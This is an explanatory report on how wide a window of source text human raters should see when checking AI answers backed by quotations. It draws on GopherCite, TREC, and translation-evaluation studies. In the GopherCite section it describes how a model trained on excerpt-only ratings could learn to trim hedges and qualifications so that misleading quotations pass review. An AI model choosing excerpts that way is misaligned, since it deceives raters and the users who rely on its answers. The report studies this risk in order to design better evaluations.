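# How Much Surrounding Context to Show Raters Around Quoted Evidence

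## What quoted evidence shows a rater, and what it can leave out

Many AI systems answer questions from documents, and some support each answer with a quotation from the document they used. A human rater then reads the question, the answer and the quoted excerpt, and decides whether the excerpt supports the answer. Developers use these ratings to measure the system and often to train it. They usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts, then adjust the answering system until its output scores well with the reward model. If raters regularly miss some kind of error, the training rewards output that contains it.

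Reading the whole source for every answer would take raters too long, so most rating screens show only part of it. The window is all the source text on the screen, including the excerpt. The narrowest window is the excerpt alone, which can be less than a sentence. A sentence window shows the full sentence containing the excerpt, and paragraph, section and whole-source windows show more.

A narrow window of context can hide a qualification, which is source text that changes what the excerpt supports, such as "not", "possibly", or a sign that the author is reporting what someone else said. The result is an out-of-context quotation, an excerpt that is copied word for word but whose source, read more fully, does not support the claim. A wider window may show the missing words, but it gives raters more to read.

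### What a program can check

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early DeepMind system that quoted evidence for its answers. Its language model is long out of date, but it is still a good example because the team published the raters' instructions in full. GopherCite sent the user's question to Google Search, read up to a few thousand tokens (word fragments) of the resulting pages, and wrote an answer followed by a page title and a quotation.

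Menick and colleagues split the checking into a mechanical part and a human part. For the mechanical part, they made the model mark where a quotation began and ended, and a program blocked any token inside the quotation that would not continue a passage from the retrieved pages. During training, they also lowered the model's score if the quotation did not match the source, had the wrong page title, or was too short. Commercial software now offers a comparable guarantee. In its *Citations* documentation, Anthropic promises "valid pointers" to the documents the developer supplied.

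Finding the quoted words in the source shows where they came from, but not whether they have the same meaning there as in the answer. For example, a program that searches for "the drug cured every patient" will find it in the sentence "Nobody at the hospital believes that the drug cured every patient".

Even a "word for word" quotation can leave out text from the middle. The worked examples that the GopherCite team first used to prompt the model include quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. One skips from the first three words of a paragraph on balance sheets to the middle of its third sentence. That cut is harmless, but a program that looks up each piece separately would accept a spliced quotation no matter what the ellipsis left out.

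### What GopherCite's raters saw

The raters were crowdworkers in the UK with at least an undergraduate degree. For training data, the researchers kept only the 113 people whose ratings agreed with the researchers' own at least 85% of the time. Each rater saw a question and two candidate answers. Beside each answer, a grey box showed the title of the page and the quoted fragment, and nothing else from the source. The box gave no web address, and raters were told not to use Google Search or any other outside help, because the researchers wanted them to assess the evidence in isolation.

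The rater ticked "plausible" if the answer was a reasonable reply, and "supported" if the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Raters who needed extra information to be convinced were to leave the second box empty. This strict standard catches answers that go beyond their excerpt, but it is much weaker against excerpts that leave something out, because a rater who sees only the excerpt often cannot tell that anything is missing. Menick and colleagues warned raters that the answer might be a deliberate lie, but assured them that the evidence was always a legitimate quotation from Wikipedia and told them to take Wikipedia to be correct. Raters could easily take this assurance that the quotation was real to mean that it also left out nothing important.

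After the ticks, the rater chose the better of the two answers. One criterion was "Answers which make you read less are better", with shorter evidence as the example. Formally, the two instructions don't conflict, because an answer with both ticks beat an answer without them, and brevity counted only when the ticks had not decided the choice.

In practice, the two instructions can together favour a misleading quotation. Suppose the source reads "It is possible that the filter works" and the answer is "The filter works". A quotation that includes "It is possible that" should fail the support test, but one that starts four words later passes and is shorter. Both instructions favour the trimmed version, and a model trained on such ratings could learn to choose its excerpts strategically.

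The team trained the reward model on 33,242 rated pairs of answers and deliberately gave it the excerpt without the rest of the page, so that it had the same information as the raters. Neither the raters nor the reward model could therefore penalise an omission, unless a rater happened to know what was missing.

On a filtered set of short factual questions, raters who saw only the quoted excerpt judged the answers from GopherCite's best version both plausible and supported 80% of the time. The team never tested whether showing raters more of the page would change their verdicts, so the study is relevant to how much context to show but does not test it. Menick and colleagues do list misleading and cherry-picked quotations among the system's limitations. Their example is a citation to one convincing study when several later ones had failed to replicate it. Even showing raters the whole first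 study would not necessarily reveal those failures.

Some ratings were doubtful for reasons unrelated to how much context raters saw. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a passage about the company's slogan. The excerpt included the word "slogan", but raters still marked the answer as supported. Their comments suggest that they could see such claims weren't literally true and accepted them anyway.

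### One passage at three widths

The following section of a council report is invented.

> **Lighting on Harbour Road**
>
> The council replaced the lamps on Harbour Road two years ago. It is possible that the dimmer light slowed traffic on the bend, though the counters ran for only one winter. Collisions fell by a third in the first year. That figure was provisional, and once the police had added their late reports, it showed no fall.
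>
> The lamp manufacturer wrote to the council before the vote on extending the scheme. The next paragraph gives the company's case in its own words, and the council has not checked any of it.
>
> The lamps last fifteen years without repair. They use half the electricity of the old ones, so the scheme pays for itself by the fourth winter. Crews can change a lamp from the pavement without closing the road.

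A system could draw three answers from it, each with an excerpt that passes any word-for-word check.

| Answer | Excerpt | What the excerpt has lost | Narrowest window that shows the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new lamps slowed traffic on the bend. | "the dimmer light slowed traffic on the bend" | A hedge: "It is possible that" | Sentence |
| Collisions fell by a third. | "Collisions fell by a third in the first year." | A negation: collisions "had not fallen at all" | Paragraph |
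| The scheme pays for itself by the fourth winter. | "the scheme pays for itself by the fourth winter" | An attribution: this is the manufacturer's case, unchecked | Section |

With GopherCite's display, a rater who followed the instructions would probably tick "supported" for all three. A sentence window exposes the dropped hedge, because the rater now reads "It is possible that" before the quoted words. It doesn't help with the collisions excerpt, which is already a complete, confident sentence and is negated only in the next one. A paragraph window includes the negation.

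The payback claim also looks supported in the paragraph window. It may look even better supported there, because the rater sees plain statements and a reason (half the electricity) but no sign that they come from a company that sells lamps. Only the section window includes the preceding paragraph, where the council disowns what follows.

Whether the lost words matter depends on the answer as well as the source. If the first answer were "The new lamps may have slowed traffic", it would be accurate even though the trimmed excerpt misrepresents the report. The same is true of "The manufacturer expects the scheme to pay for itself by the fourth winter", although the rater would need the wider window to confirm it.

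The example pairs losses with widths only for convenience. An attribution can also open the sentence ("According to the manufacturer, ..."), and a hedge can sit in a methods section ten pages away. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) gives a real case of the third kind, in which a system quoted as fact a statement about property rights in India that its source had offered as an option in a multiple-choice question.

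Software can prevent the first kind of cut without the rater's help. Anthropic splits plain-text documents and PDFs into sentences before the model cites them, so the model can cite one sentence or several consecutive sentences, but not part of a sentence. This rule would keep "It is possible that" in the quotation, but it would not change the collision sentence.

### What raters see in current practice

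The nearest current counterpart to GopherCite's rating task is the support evaluation at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplies the human assessors, who grade each sentence of an answer as having full, partial or no support after reading the first passage the system cited for it.

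*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection the passages come from in more detail. Each passage has a title and ten consecutive sentences from a web page, typically 500 to 1,000 characters, or roughly 80 to 170 words. A new passage starts every five sentences. The whole Harbour Road section is nine sentences long, so it would just fit in one passage.

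The organisers made these cuts in advance by counting sentences. A system can pick which passage to cite but not where it starts, so it cannot make the easy trims that GopherCite's format allowed. A cut can still separate a claim from its context by accident. If a passage happened to begin with "The lamps last fifteen years without repair", the council's disclaimer would be in the previous passage and the assessor would never see it.

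Assessors can use the middle grade, partial support, for an overstatement. But the definition of that grade covers sentences in which some parts have support and others don't, and it doesn't mention hedges or attributions. Two careful assessors could both notice that "The new lamps slowed traffic" leaves out the word "possible" and still grade it differently.

Other recent projects show raters either less context than TREC does or more. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates answers to veterinary questions, gives annotators excerpts and the source's title, with the instruction "Do not judge whether the claim is factually correct in general". *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026), which deals with claims stated more strongly than their evidence warrants, also limits annotators to the cited passage on the screen. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) shows more context, putting the full text of the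 source beside each claim and asking annotators to pick up to three sentences as the strongest evidence for or against it. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business records, provides a searchable source browser with the cited evidence highlighted, but annotators must decide whether the answer follows from the highlighted records alone.

GopherCite asked raters whether the evidence showed the answer to be true, so a rater who approved the collision claim made a mistake, though an excusable one. Under *VetScore*'s narrow instructions, the same rater would be right, because the excerpt supports the claim and raters are not meant to consider the rest of the page. This rule is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it also counts out-of-context quotations as successes. A designer who wants to catch them has to change the question as well as show raters more of the page.

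### Counting the answers that slip through

To compare windows, we need to measure the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong or unsupported answers that raters accept. If raters see 200 answers, of which 40 are unsupported, and accept 10 of those 40, the false positive rate is 25%. This is different from the share of accepted answers that are bad. If the raters also accept 150 of the 160 good answers, then 10 of the 160 accepted answers are bad, or about 6%. That share would change with the proportion of bad answers in the set, even if the raters judged exactly as before.

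But somebody has to know which 40 answers were unsupported, and careful reading does not always settle it. After the 2024 round of TREC, Thakur and colleagues took cases where the NIST assessor and an automatic judge (OpenAI's GPT-4o) had given different grades, and had an independent person grade them afresh. Where the assessor had worked without seeing GPT-4o's grade, the independent person agreed with the assessor 31% of the time and with GPT-4o 51% of the time. Some assessors had graded a sentence as fully supported when the passage did not support it at all, and Thakur and colleagues suspect that they were relying on what they remembered about the topic. Others had graded a sentence as unsupported because they overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, even with only ten sentences on the screen.

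One way round the problem is to use questions with an answer key. Several of the judging experiments that bear on window size take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). *QuALITY* contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on 381 texts. Three quarters of the texts are stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, and the rest are articles from *Slate* and other non-fiction. The texts average 5,159 tokens including punctuation, which is nearer 4,000 words than the 5,000 people often cite.

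The question writers and the people who checked their questions read the whole text first. A new group of readers, three per question and with no time limit, got 93.5% right by majority vote. Pang and colleagues also ran a speed test that gave people 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to answer. On half of the questions, most of them picked a wrong option, and those questions form the hard subset.

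The checkers also estimated how much of the text a reader needs to answer correctly. They chose "at least a long paragraph or two" in 81.3% of judgments for the hard questions and 73.9% for the easy ones. If these estimates are right, a sentence window would be too small for most QuALITY questions. But the percentages are rough, because the checkers agreed poorly (a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

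An answer key makes false positives easy to count, since a judge who picks a wrong option has accepted a wrong answer, but it doesn't show why the judge picked it. Readers can choose a wrong option in QuALITY for many reasons besides a missing negation or an unnoticed narrator. Most of the texts are also fiction, where hedges and attributions work differently than in a council report or a medical paper. Experiments on QuALITY can measure how well people judge answers with limited access to a long text, which is relevant to deciding how much context to show raters, but they don't measure how often qualifications are missing.

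## How often the missing qualification lies outside the quotation, and how far away

Showing raters more context helps only when a quotation omits a qualification and the added text includes it. A designer therefore needs to know how common out-of-context quotations are and how far the missing text usually is from the excerpt. Published error rates range from about one in a thousand citations to almost a third of summaries, mostly because researchers counted different things. Data on distance are harder to find, but a team can measure it in its own system's quotations.

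### Reach

Take a set of out-of-context quotations and mark the missing qualification in each source. The reach of a window, written F(w), is the share of those qualifications that fall inside a window of size w:

F(w) = (missing qualifications inside the window) / (all missing qualifications)

Suppose a team finds 40 out-of-context quotations. In 10 of them the missing words are elsewhere in the quoted sentence, in 14 elsewhere in the paragraph, in 8 elsewhere in the section, and in 8 further away. F(sentence) is then 10/40, or 25%. F(paragraph) is 24/40, or 60%, F(section) is 80%, and F(whole source) is 100%.

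The potential gain from a wider window is the rise in F(w) multiplied by the share of quotations that are out of context. Going from sentence to paragraph shows raters another 35% of the missing qualifications. If 5% of quotations are out of context, that is 17 or 18 in every 1,000 quotations. If 0.2% are, it is less than one in 1,000. Both figures are upper limits on the errors prevented, since raters can overlook text they are shown.

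### How many quotations lose their context

The most careful count is in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, where Theodora Worledge, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Carlos Guestrin compared seven systems that answer questions with citations. They used 480 queries: ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and health questions. Thirty-one Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a screening task judged the citations.

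One of the seven systems gave GPT-4 the query and a set of source snippets and required it to answer in word-for-word quotes. The researchers ran it ten times per query and kept the answer with the fewest unquoted words. The quotations averaged 14.5 words, about the length of a short sentence.

A citation passed if its source supported at least one claim in the sentence that cited it. The researchers then reviewed citations that the annotators had marked as failing, discarded those marked by mistake, and sorted the real errors by type. They published this breakdown for four of the seven systems.

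| How the system produced the answer | Citations sampled | Out of context | Other citation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct quotations | 1,383 | 3 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Concise rewrite of the quotations | 998 | 1 (0.1%) | 22 |
| GPT-4 from memory, with citations added afterwards | 193 | 5 (2.6%) | 29 |
| Google Gemini | 244 | 1 (0.4%) | 27 |

Direct quotation removed every kind of citation error in the sample except quoting out of context, which occurred three times. With only three cases, the rate is imprecise. Assuming the citations are independent, its 95% interval runs from about 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 160.

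The system that wrote its answer first and looked for sources afterward had the highest rate of out-of-context citations. Software that searches for text resembling a finished sentence may well find passages that match only in wording, though five cases are limited evidence. Even for this system, out-of-context citations were a minority of the 34 errors. In 23 of the 34, the source shared keywords with the answer but did not support it.

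In the property-rights case mentioned earlier, which Worledge and colleagues describe in detail, the search was "right to property according to the constitution of india is a", and the system answered with the quotation "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". On the source page, from a study-help site, those words are the first of two numbered statements, introduced by "Consider the following statements" and followed by a question about which are correct. The missing introduction works like an attribution, because it shows that the statement is not the page's own claim. It comes immediately before the quotation, so a paragraph window would include it. A sentence window might not, depending on whether the software treats the colon before the list as the end of a sentence.

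The rate of 3 in 1,383 is probably too low. Annotators saw the quotation highlighted in a snippet of about 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words, and their guidelines told them that they did not need to open any websites. GPT-4 had chosen its quotations from the same snippets, so neither the model nor the annotators would have seen a disclaimer two paragraphs further up. The researchers also reviewed only citations that an annotator had failed, so they did not count errors that the annotators overlooked.

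The observed rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of losses visible in the snippet and by the share of those that annotators caught. Nobody measured either share. If each were one half, the true rate would be about 0.9% instead of the observed 0.2%.

However, these annotators were looking for this kind of error. Their guidelines told them to trust that every quotation was word for word, but warned, with a worked example, that it could still be out of context. Some were too strict. In a second tally, with a slightly different total of 1,466 citations, annotators failed 16 and the researchers upheld only 3 of those failures. In 7 of the 13 false alarms, the annotator had ignored context that showed the citation to be sound.

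The count of three also depends on how Worledge and colleagues sorted the errors. When asked what happened to the fourth member of Destiny's Child, the system replied with first-person quotations from an interview with the singer LaTavia Roberson, such as "I was dismissed from the group", but never named the speaker. The attribution is clearly missing, but the researchers classed this as a failure of fluency and usefulness, so it is not one of the three.

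Finally, GPT-4 was instructed to be concise and to quote, and it was not rewarded for persuading annotators. The table is therefore best read as a rate of accidental omissions, and a model trained to win raters' approval could do worse.

### Why other counts come out higher

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, report rates more than fifteen times as high as the rate for GPT-4's direct quotations. They studied deep-research systems, in which several AI agents search the web and write a long report with citations. Early on, a component called the searcher copies snippets from web pages for the other agents to use. The researchers gave a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the full page for each snippet and checked whether the page supported the whole snippet. Snippets that were not fully supported received the label "snippet missing context".

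On 20 research questions, 3.8% of 189 snippets in Nvidia's AI-Q and 6.4% of 110 in a system called MS-Agent received the label, or about seven snippets in each. Snippets were still among the most reliable text in both systems. By comparison, the AI-Q agent that rewrites search results into notes made mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences sampled.

The test is poor at detecting lost context, so the higher rate may not be due to the judge having the whole page. The judge's instructions count a statement as fully supported if most of its information is "supported by or extracted from the documents", and any snippet copied from the page meets that standard. The Harbour Road line "Collisions fell by a third in the first year" should therefore pass, although the council withdraws it in the next sentence.

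It is also unclear which test produced the numbers. Hirsch and colleagues describe the check on support in the main text, but in an appendix they describe checking whether the snippet appears verbatim in the page. If they ran the second check, the failures are copying errors unrelated to context. They compared the judge with human annotators on 50 sentences, and the two agreed on 76%, but those were sentences the agents had written, not snippets. They also did not record what was missing or where. The 4% to 6% range could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of out-of-context quotation.

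The highest figure comes from news summaries. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) collected 1,600 summaries that 16 programs had assembled by copying sentences, or parts of sentences, from 100 news articles. Human annotators, who saw the full article with the copied text underlined, found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries.

Most of these problems would confuse readers more than mislead them. In 15.4% of the summaries, a word such as "he" or "that" had no clear referent, and in 10.7% a connecting word such as "but" appeared without the text it connected to. Clear misrepresentations were rarer. In 3.9%, a pronoun pointed to the wrong thing, and in 1.1%, two pieces of text appeared to have a connection that the article did not make. A further 4.9% were misleading in some other way. That last group could include lost negations, hedges and attributions, which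 Zhang and colleagues do not categorize separately. Citing the 30% figure as the rate of misleading quotation therefore overstates that rate several times over.

Counting by summary instead of by extract inflates the rate further, because a summary contains several extracts and fails if any one of them does. If a three-sentence summary has a 30% chance of a problem, and the sentences fail independently, each sentence has only about an 11% chance. Summaries also put sentences from distant parts of the article side by side, which creates false connections that a single quotation cannot have. Of the 16 programs, the one that copied the first three sentences of the article caused the fewest problems. The two that picked the pieces that best matched a human-written summary caused the most. A system that has to quote several sentences would do better to take consecutive ones.

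None of the three teams varied the window, so their results bear on the choice of width without testing it.

### Where the missing words sit

These researchers sorted errors by kind, not by distance. Some of their examples include the surrounding text, and in those the missing words are close to the quotation.

Zhang and colleagues reproduce a CNN article about Mount Everest. It opens by saying that most climbers fail to reach the summit, adds two short sentences about the trash they leave, and continues, "That's why an experienced climbing group" plans to collect the waste. One program dropped the two sentences about trash, so its summary gives the climbers' failure as the reason for the clean-up. The missing text comes directly before the copied sentence, but a paragraph window would not show it because the article starts a new paragraph at "That's why". News sites often use one-sentence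 paragraphs, so a paragraph window there may be no wider than a sentence window. Specifying the window in sentences or characters is safer than relying on the source's layout.

Another program, summarizing the same article, joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash" and left out "attempting to climb the peak", so the climbers seem to have died cleaning up trash. The rest of the original sentence is enough to correct that impression.

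In the worked example from Worledge and colleagues' guidelines, an answer quotes a sentence on how producers isolate lithium, then adds the quotation "These uses consume more than three-quarters of lithium production". In the source, "these uses" are the glass, grease, batteries and other products listed in the sentence just before that one.

All of this favours showing raters a few sentences of context, but the examples are not a fair sample. Short examples are easier to print, and the annotators who had only a snippet could not have found a missing qualification far from the quotation.

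In scientific writing, the qualification is likely to be further from the quotation, because a scientist may cite a method in a neutral sentence and spend the next few sentences on its faults. Athar and Teufel (2012), in *Context-Enhanced Citation Sentiment Detection*, labelled citations by the dominant opinion in the whole passage about the cited work, which they considered closer to the truth than a label based on the citing sentence alone. *Detection of Implicit Citations for Sentiment Detection* (2012) describes a collection in which annotators labelled every mention of a cited paper, and concludes that much of the opinion lies outside the citing sentence. Both papers are about praise and criticism, not negations, hedges or attributions as such. But if an answer claims that a scientist endorsed a method, leaving out the criticism is as misleading as leaving out a "not", so a sentence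 window is too narrow for claims of that kind.

The text that supports a claim can also be spread out. In *WICE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) took sentences from Wikipedia and had annotators mark the supporting sentences in the cited web pages, which had about 120 sentences per claim. Among claims with at least some support, more than 90% needed more than one sentence of evidence. When the researchers split the claims into single facts, 64% of the facts still did. These figures are probably lower for ordinary Wikipedia claims, because the researchers removed claims that a program could easily verify and kept only 16.3%. The study also measured support, not missing qualifications. Still, a rater who sees a one-sentence excerpt will often find it insufficient even when the source supports the claim.

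Whether a window contains the missing qualification depends on how the window is positioned as well as how far the qualification is from the excerpt. The qualification can come before the excerpt, as in the lithium case, or after it, as with the Harbour Road collisions. A window centred on the excerpt covers both sides equally, but a passage cut in advance may not. Suppose a fixed passage has ten sentences, like those at TREC, and the excerpt is equally likely to be any one of them. A qualification one sentence before the excerpt would be in the passage 90% of the time, and a qualification five sentences before it would be there half the time. A ten-sentence window centred on the excerpt would always include at least four sentences on either side. In the study by Worledge and colleagues, Gemini's snippets were centred on the cited sentence, while the others came from text already cut into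 chunks.

### Measuring reach for a particular system

F(w) depends on the documents and on whoever chooses the excerpts, so a figure from news summaries would be a poor guide to legal advice. To measure it, a reader takes answers and excerpts from the system that raters will judge, reads the whole source for each pair, and decides whether it supports the answer. If the excerpt alone seemed to support the answer but the whole source does not, the reader marks the nearest words that are enough to reveal the problem. The reader also records whether those words are a negation, a hedge or an attribution, which side of the excerpt they are on, and how many sentences away they are. F(w) can then be calculated for any window by counting.

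Two people should mark each source separately and then settle their differences. Kamoi and colleagues found that annotators who agreed that a source supported a claim picked exactly the same supporting sentences only 56.1% of the time. A one-sentence disagreement can move a case from one window to the next.

Forty marked cases give a rough estimate. In the example at the start of this section, F(paragraph) was 60%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%. That is precise enough to show that a paragraph window misses a good share of the losses, but not to choose between a paragraph and, say, eight sentences.

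Finding the forty out-of-context quotations takes the most work. If 3.8% of quotations are out of context, readers have to go through about 1,050 sources to find them. At the rate Worledge and colleagues found for direct quotations, they would have to go through more than 18,000.

A program can pick out quotations with words like "not", "may" or "according to" nearby. Reading only those quotations finds cases faster but distorts F(w), because the program finds missing qualifications that are close to the quotation and skips those far away. Reading a random sample of the remaining quotations as well, and giving each case found there more weight, corrects the distortion.

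Suppose a team has 1,000 quotations, and the program flags 200 that have such a word in the same paragraph. Readers check all 200 and find 12 that are out of context, each with the missing words in the paragraph. They also check 80 of the other 800 and find 2, both with the missing words elsewhere in the section. A plain count puts F(paragraph) at 12/14, or 86%. But the readers checked only a tenth of the unflagged quotations, so each of the 2 stands for 10. The corrected estimate is 12/(12 + 20), or about 38%. This estimate is shaky because two cases account for most of the total, but it is much closer to the truth than 86%, which is high mainly because the program searched only the paragraph.

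### Losses that no nearby window can show

Some qualifications are in the source but far from the excerpt. A historian may set out a theory in chapter two and reject it in chapter nine. A judge may spend several pages on the losing side's argument before ruling against it. If the council had put its correction to the collision figure in an appendix forty pages later, the sentence, the paragraph and the section would all have supported the claim that collisions fell. These cases make up the gap between F(section) and 100%, and showing raters slightly more context does not close it. Documents that dispute other people's views or put corrections at the end are likely to have a larger gap than a twenty-sentence news item.

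Some missing qualifications are not contained in any particular phrase. A review may describe one trial in which a drug worked and nine in which it failed. A rater shown a quotation about the successful trial would have to read most of the review to learn that it was the exception. Satire causes a similar problem, because the tone of the whole piece changes what each sentence supports. Annotators should count such cases separately, as visible only in the whole source. If annotators leave these cases out because there is no phrase to mark, narrow windows will appear to capture a larger share of the missing qualifications than they do.

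Retraction notices and later editions, like the failed replications in the GopherCite team's example, are in separate documents from the source. F(w) counts only text in the source, so it leaves them out. F(whole source) would therefore be 100% even for a system that quoted only retracted papers.

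## Choosing a sentence, a paragraph or a section: what raters catch

A qualification on the screen helps only if the rater reads it, sees that it bears on the excerpt, and marks the answer down. The noticing rate, written r(w), is the share of the qualifications inside a window of size w that raters notice and act on. The share of out-of-context quotations that raters catch is reach multiplied by noticing:

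share caught = F(w) × r(w)

The noticing rates below are invented, but the reach figures are those of the 40 out-of-context quotations in the earlier example.

| Window | Missing words inside the window | Noticing rate | Quotations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 10 of 40 | 90% | 9 |
| Paragraph | 24 of 40 | 75% | 18 |
| Section | 32 of 40 | 50% | 16 |

Here the section window shows eight more qualifications than the paragraph window, but raters catch two fewer. They would catch more with the section window only if r(section) were above 18/32, or about 56%. The choice between the two therefore depends on how quickly raters' attention declines as the text gets longer.

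A high noticing rate means little without the share of sound answers that the same raters accept, because a rater who rejects every answer reaches 100%.

### No direct test found

Literature searches found no experiment that shows raters the same quotation in windows of different widths and counts the negations, hedges and attributions they miss. One may exist, but the studies below provide only indirect evidence about r(w).

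*Attributable by Construction* (2026), the closest study that uses cited evidence, compares three systems that summarise several documents with citations. One cites whole passages, another cites spans shorter than a sentence, about 34 tokens per claim, and the third ties each span to a single claim and cites about 22 tokens per claim. Three annotators judged 255 claims from each system without knowing which system had written them. They rated 68% of claims as fully supported with whole passages, 82% with the longer spans and 89% with the shortest. They also worked fastest with the shortest spans.

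These results do not show that short windows make better raters. Each system wrote its own claims, so the claims with short citations may have been better supported, and an automatic evaluator ranked the systems in the same order. Raters can also approve a claim quickly when the excerpt leaves out a qualifier such as "possibly". The researchers measured support and speed but did not count the qualifications that raters missed.

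Experimenters have varied the surrounding text in other rating tasks, mostly judgments of translations, but also of dialogue and abusive comments. Applying their findings to quoted evidence is an inference.

### Translators with the whole document on the screen

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, give the best reason to doubt that showing raters more text is enough. They hired ten professional translators to judge Korean translations of 23 English documents from news, social media and fiction. Nine machine systems and one human produced the translations. For each segment (a sentence or paragraph), the raters highlighted errors, labelled each one major or minor, and gave a score out of 100.

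Each translated segment appeared in three displays, and two raters judged it in each, for a total of 18,420 judgments. The first display showed the segment alone. The second showed it in its document, with the rest translated by the same system. The third showed it in a mixed document, which had the same content in the same order but took neighbouring segments from different systems, so a name or the level of politeness could change from one sentence to the next.

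| | Segment alone | Real document | Mixed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 85.56 | 86.11 | 86.93 |
| Errors marked per segment | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Segments with no error marked | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.7% |

The mixed documents scored slightly higher, and all the differences fell inside the three-point margin the researchers had set in advance. About half of the error marks fell in the first or last fifth of a segment, and that share was the same in all three displays. If the raters had judged each segment against its neighbours, the mixed documents should have scored lower and collected more errors, especially near the joins.

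Raters could see the clashes. In a separate check, three of them compared 102 pairs of passages, each a real and a mixed version of the same text, and said which read as the work of one consistent translator. They picked the real one 87.3% of the time.

Raters probably largely ignored the neighbouring text in mixed documents and judged each segment on its own. Scores for segments shown alone explained 52% of the variation in scores from mixed documents, but only 20% of the variation in scores from real ones. Kim and colleagues think the context in real documents did influence raters, but affected each rater differently, so the average scores hardly changed.

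Some of that gap between 52% and 20% could be an artefact of how raters were assigned. Two people scored each real document from start to finish, so a harsh rater lowered the scores throughout. One system's segments were scattered over several mixed documents, and so probably over more raters, whose harshness would partly average out. That alone would make the mixed scores easier to predict. The table does not depend on this argument, though, and already shows that raters did not penalise the clashes.

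Kim and colleagues blame the form for raters' failure to report inconsistencies between sentences they could see. The form asked only about errors and scores for single segments. When two neighbouring sentences give one company two different names, neither sentence is wrong on its own, so raters had nowhere to record the problem.

This suggests that showing more context around quoted evidence will not help much if the rating question still asks only about the excerpt. But raters could notice a missing negation much more often than the Korean results on inconsistent names suggest. The mixed documents kept the source's meaning intact, and no segment reversed what a neighbouring one said. A rater who reads that the late reports "showed no fall" in collisions has an obvious response, which is to leave the "supported" box empty.

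An earlier experiment did find that context changed verdicts. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) re-examined a claim that a Chinese-to-English system matched professional translators. They asked professional translators to compare human and machine translations of news text and choose the better one or declare a tie. The raters judged both single sentences in random order and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. On faithfulness to the Chinese, they preferred the machine in 50% of sentence comparisons but only 37% of article comparisons. On the quality of the English alone, they preferred it in 32% of sentence comparisons and 22% of article comparisons.

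In one article about a phone app, the human translator used the name "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" at different points. A rater who saw only one sentence could not know that the name kept changing.

Läubli and colleagues changed how much text raters judged at once along with how much context they saw. A small advantage in each sentence adds up over eight sentences, even if raters never use one sentence to interpret another. That could explain the result on English quality, where raters already favoured the human version when judging single sentences. It explains the faithfulness result less well, because raters judging single sentences slightly favoured the machine, 103 to 86, and adding up those judgments should have favoured the machine further. The sizes of these shifts are uncertain because each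 question had four raters and agreement among them was low.

The shifting app name is the same sort of fault that the Korean raters saw and did not mark. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the important difference seems to be the question raters were asked. Läubli and colleagues asked which text was better as a whole, so inconsistencies counted against a text. When Kim and colleagues asked a similar question in their check on paired passages, their raters also used the context.

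In large evaluation campaigns, agreement between raters has both risen and fallen when they saw more context. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compares two years of WMT, an annual contest for translation systems. In 2019 raters saw one segment at a time, and in 2020 they saw the full document on one scrollable page. When scores within 15 points of each other were counted as agreement, Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.28 to 0.33 for whole-document scores and fell from 0.43 to 0.39 for averaged segment scores. The two years used different texts and systems, so the display may not have caused either change.

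The 2020 page also let raters go back and change a segment's score after reading further, and they changed 1.9% of the scores. Many had probably read ahead and had nothing to correct, but the low rate raises the concern that raters who have already judged the highlighted words may not reconsider when they reach a qualification two sentences later.

### How many sentences are enough

In *On Context Span Needed for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Castilho, Popović and Way (2020) asked how far someone has to look for context, which is the question closest to a designer's. They showed 300 isolated English sentences from reviews, subtitles and *Alice in Wonderland* to speakers of 18 other languages. Participants said whether they could translate each sentence confidently enough to publish the result. For 107 of the sentences, more than 40% of participants said they could not.

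The researchers dropped 12 of these, for reasons such as a garbled original, and showed the other 95 again with the two sentences before them. For 22 of the 95, more than 40% still said no. By this rather lenient standard, two sentences of context settled about three quarters of the cases that needed help. Unknown words and faulty English were prominent among the remaining obstacles, and more context does little about either. The survey never showed the sentences that follow, although translators into some languages would have to read two sentences further to settle one of the researchers' own examples, "Are you sure?"

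These figures are closer to measuring how far away the missing context is than whether people notice it is missing, and they describe people who knew that something was missing. A translator who reads "I put it in my car" can tell that "it" stands for something. But "Collisions fell by a third in the first year" sounds complete and confident, and nothing in it prompts a rater to look further. Two or three sentences may well be enough to include the missing words, but Castilho and colleagues give no reason to think raters would look for them.

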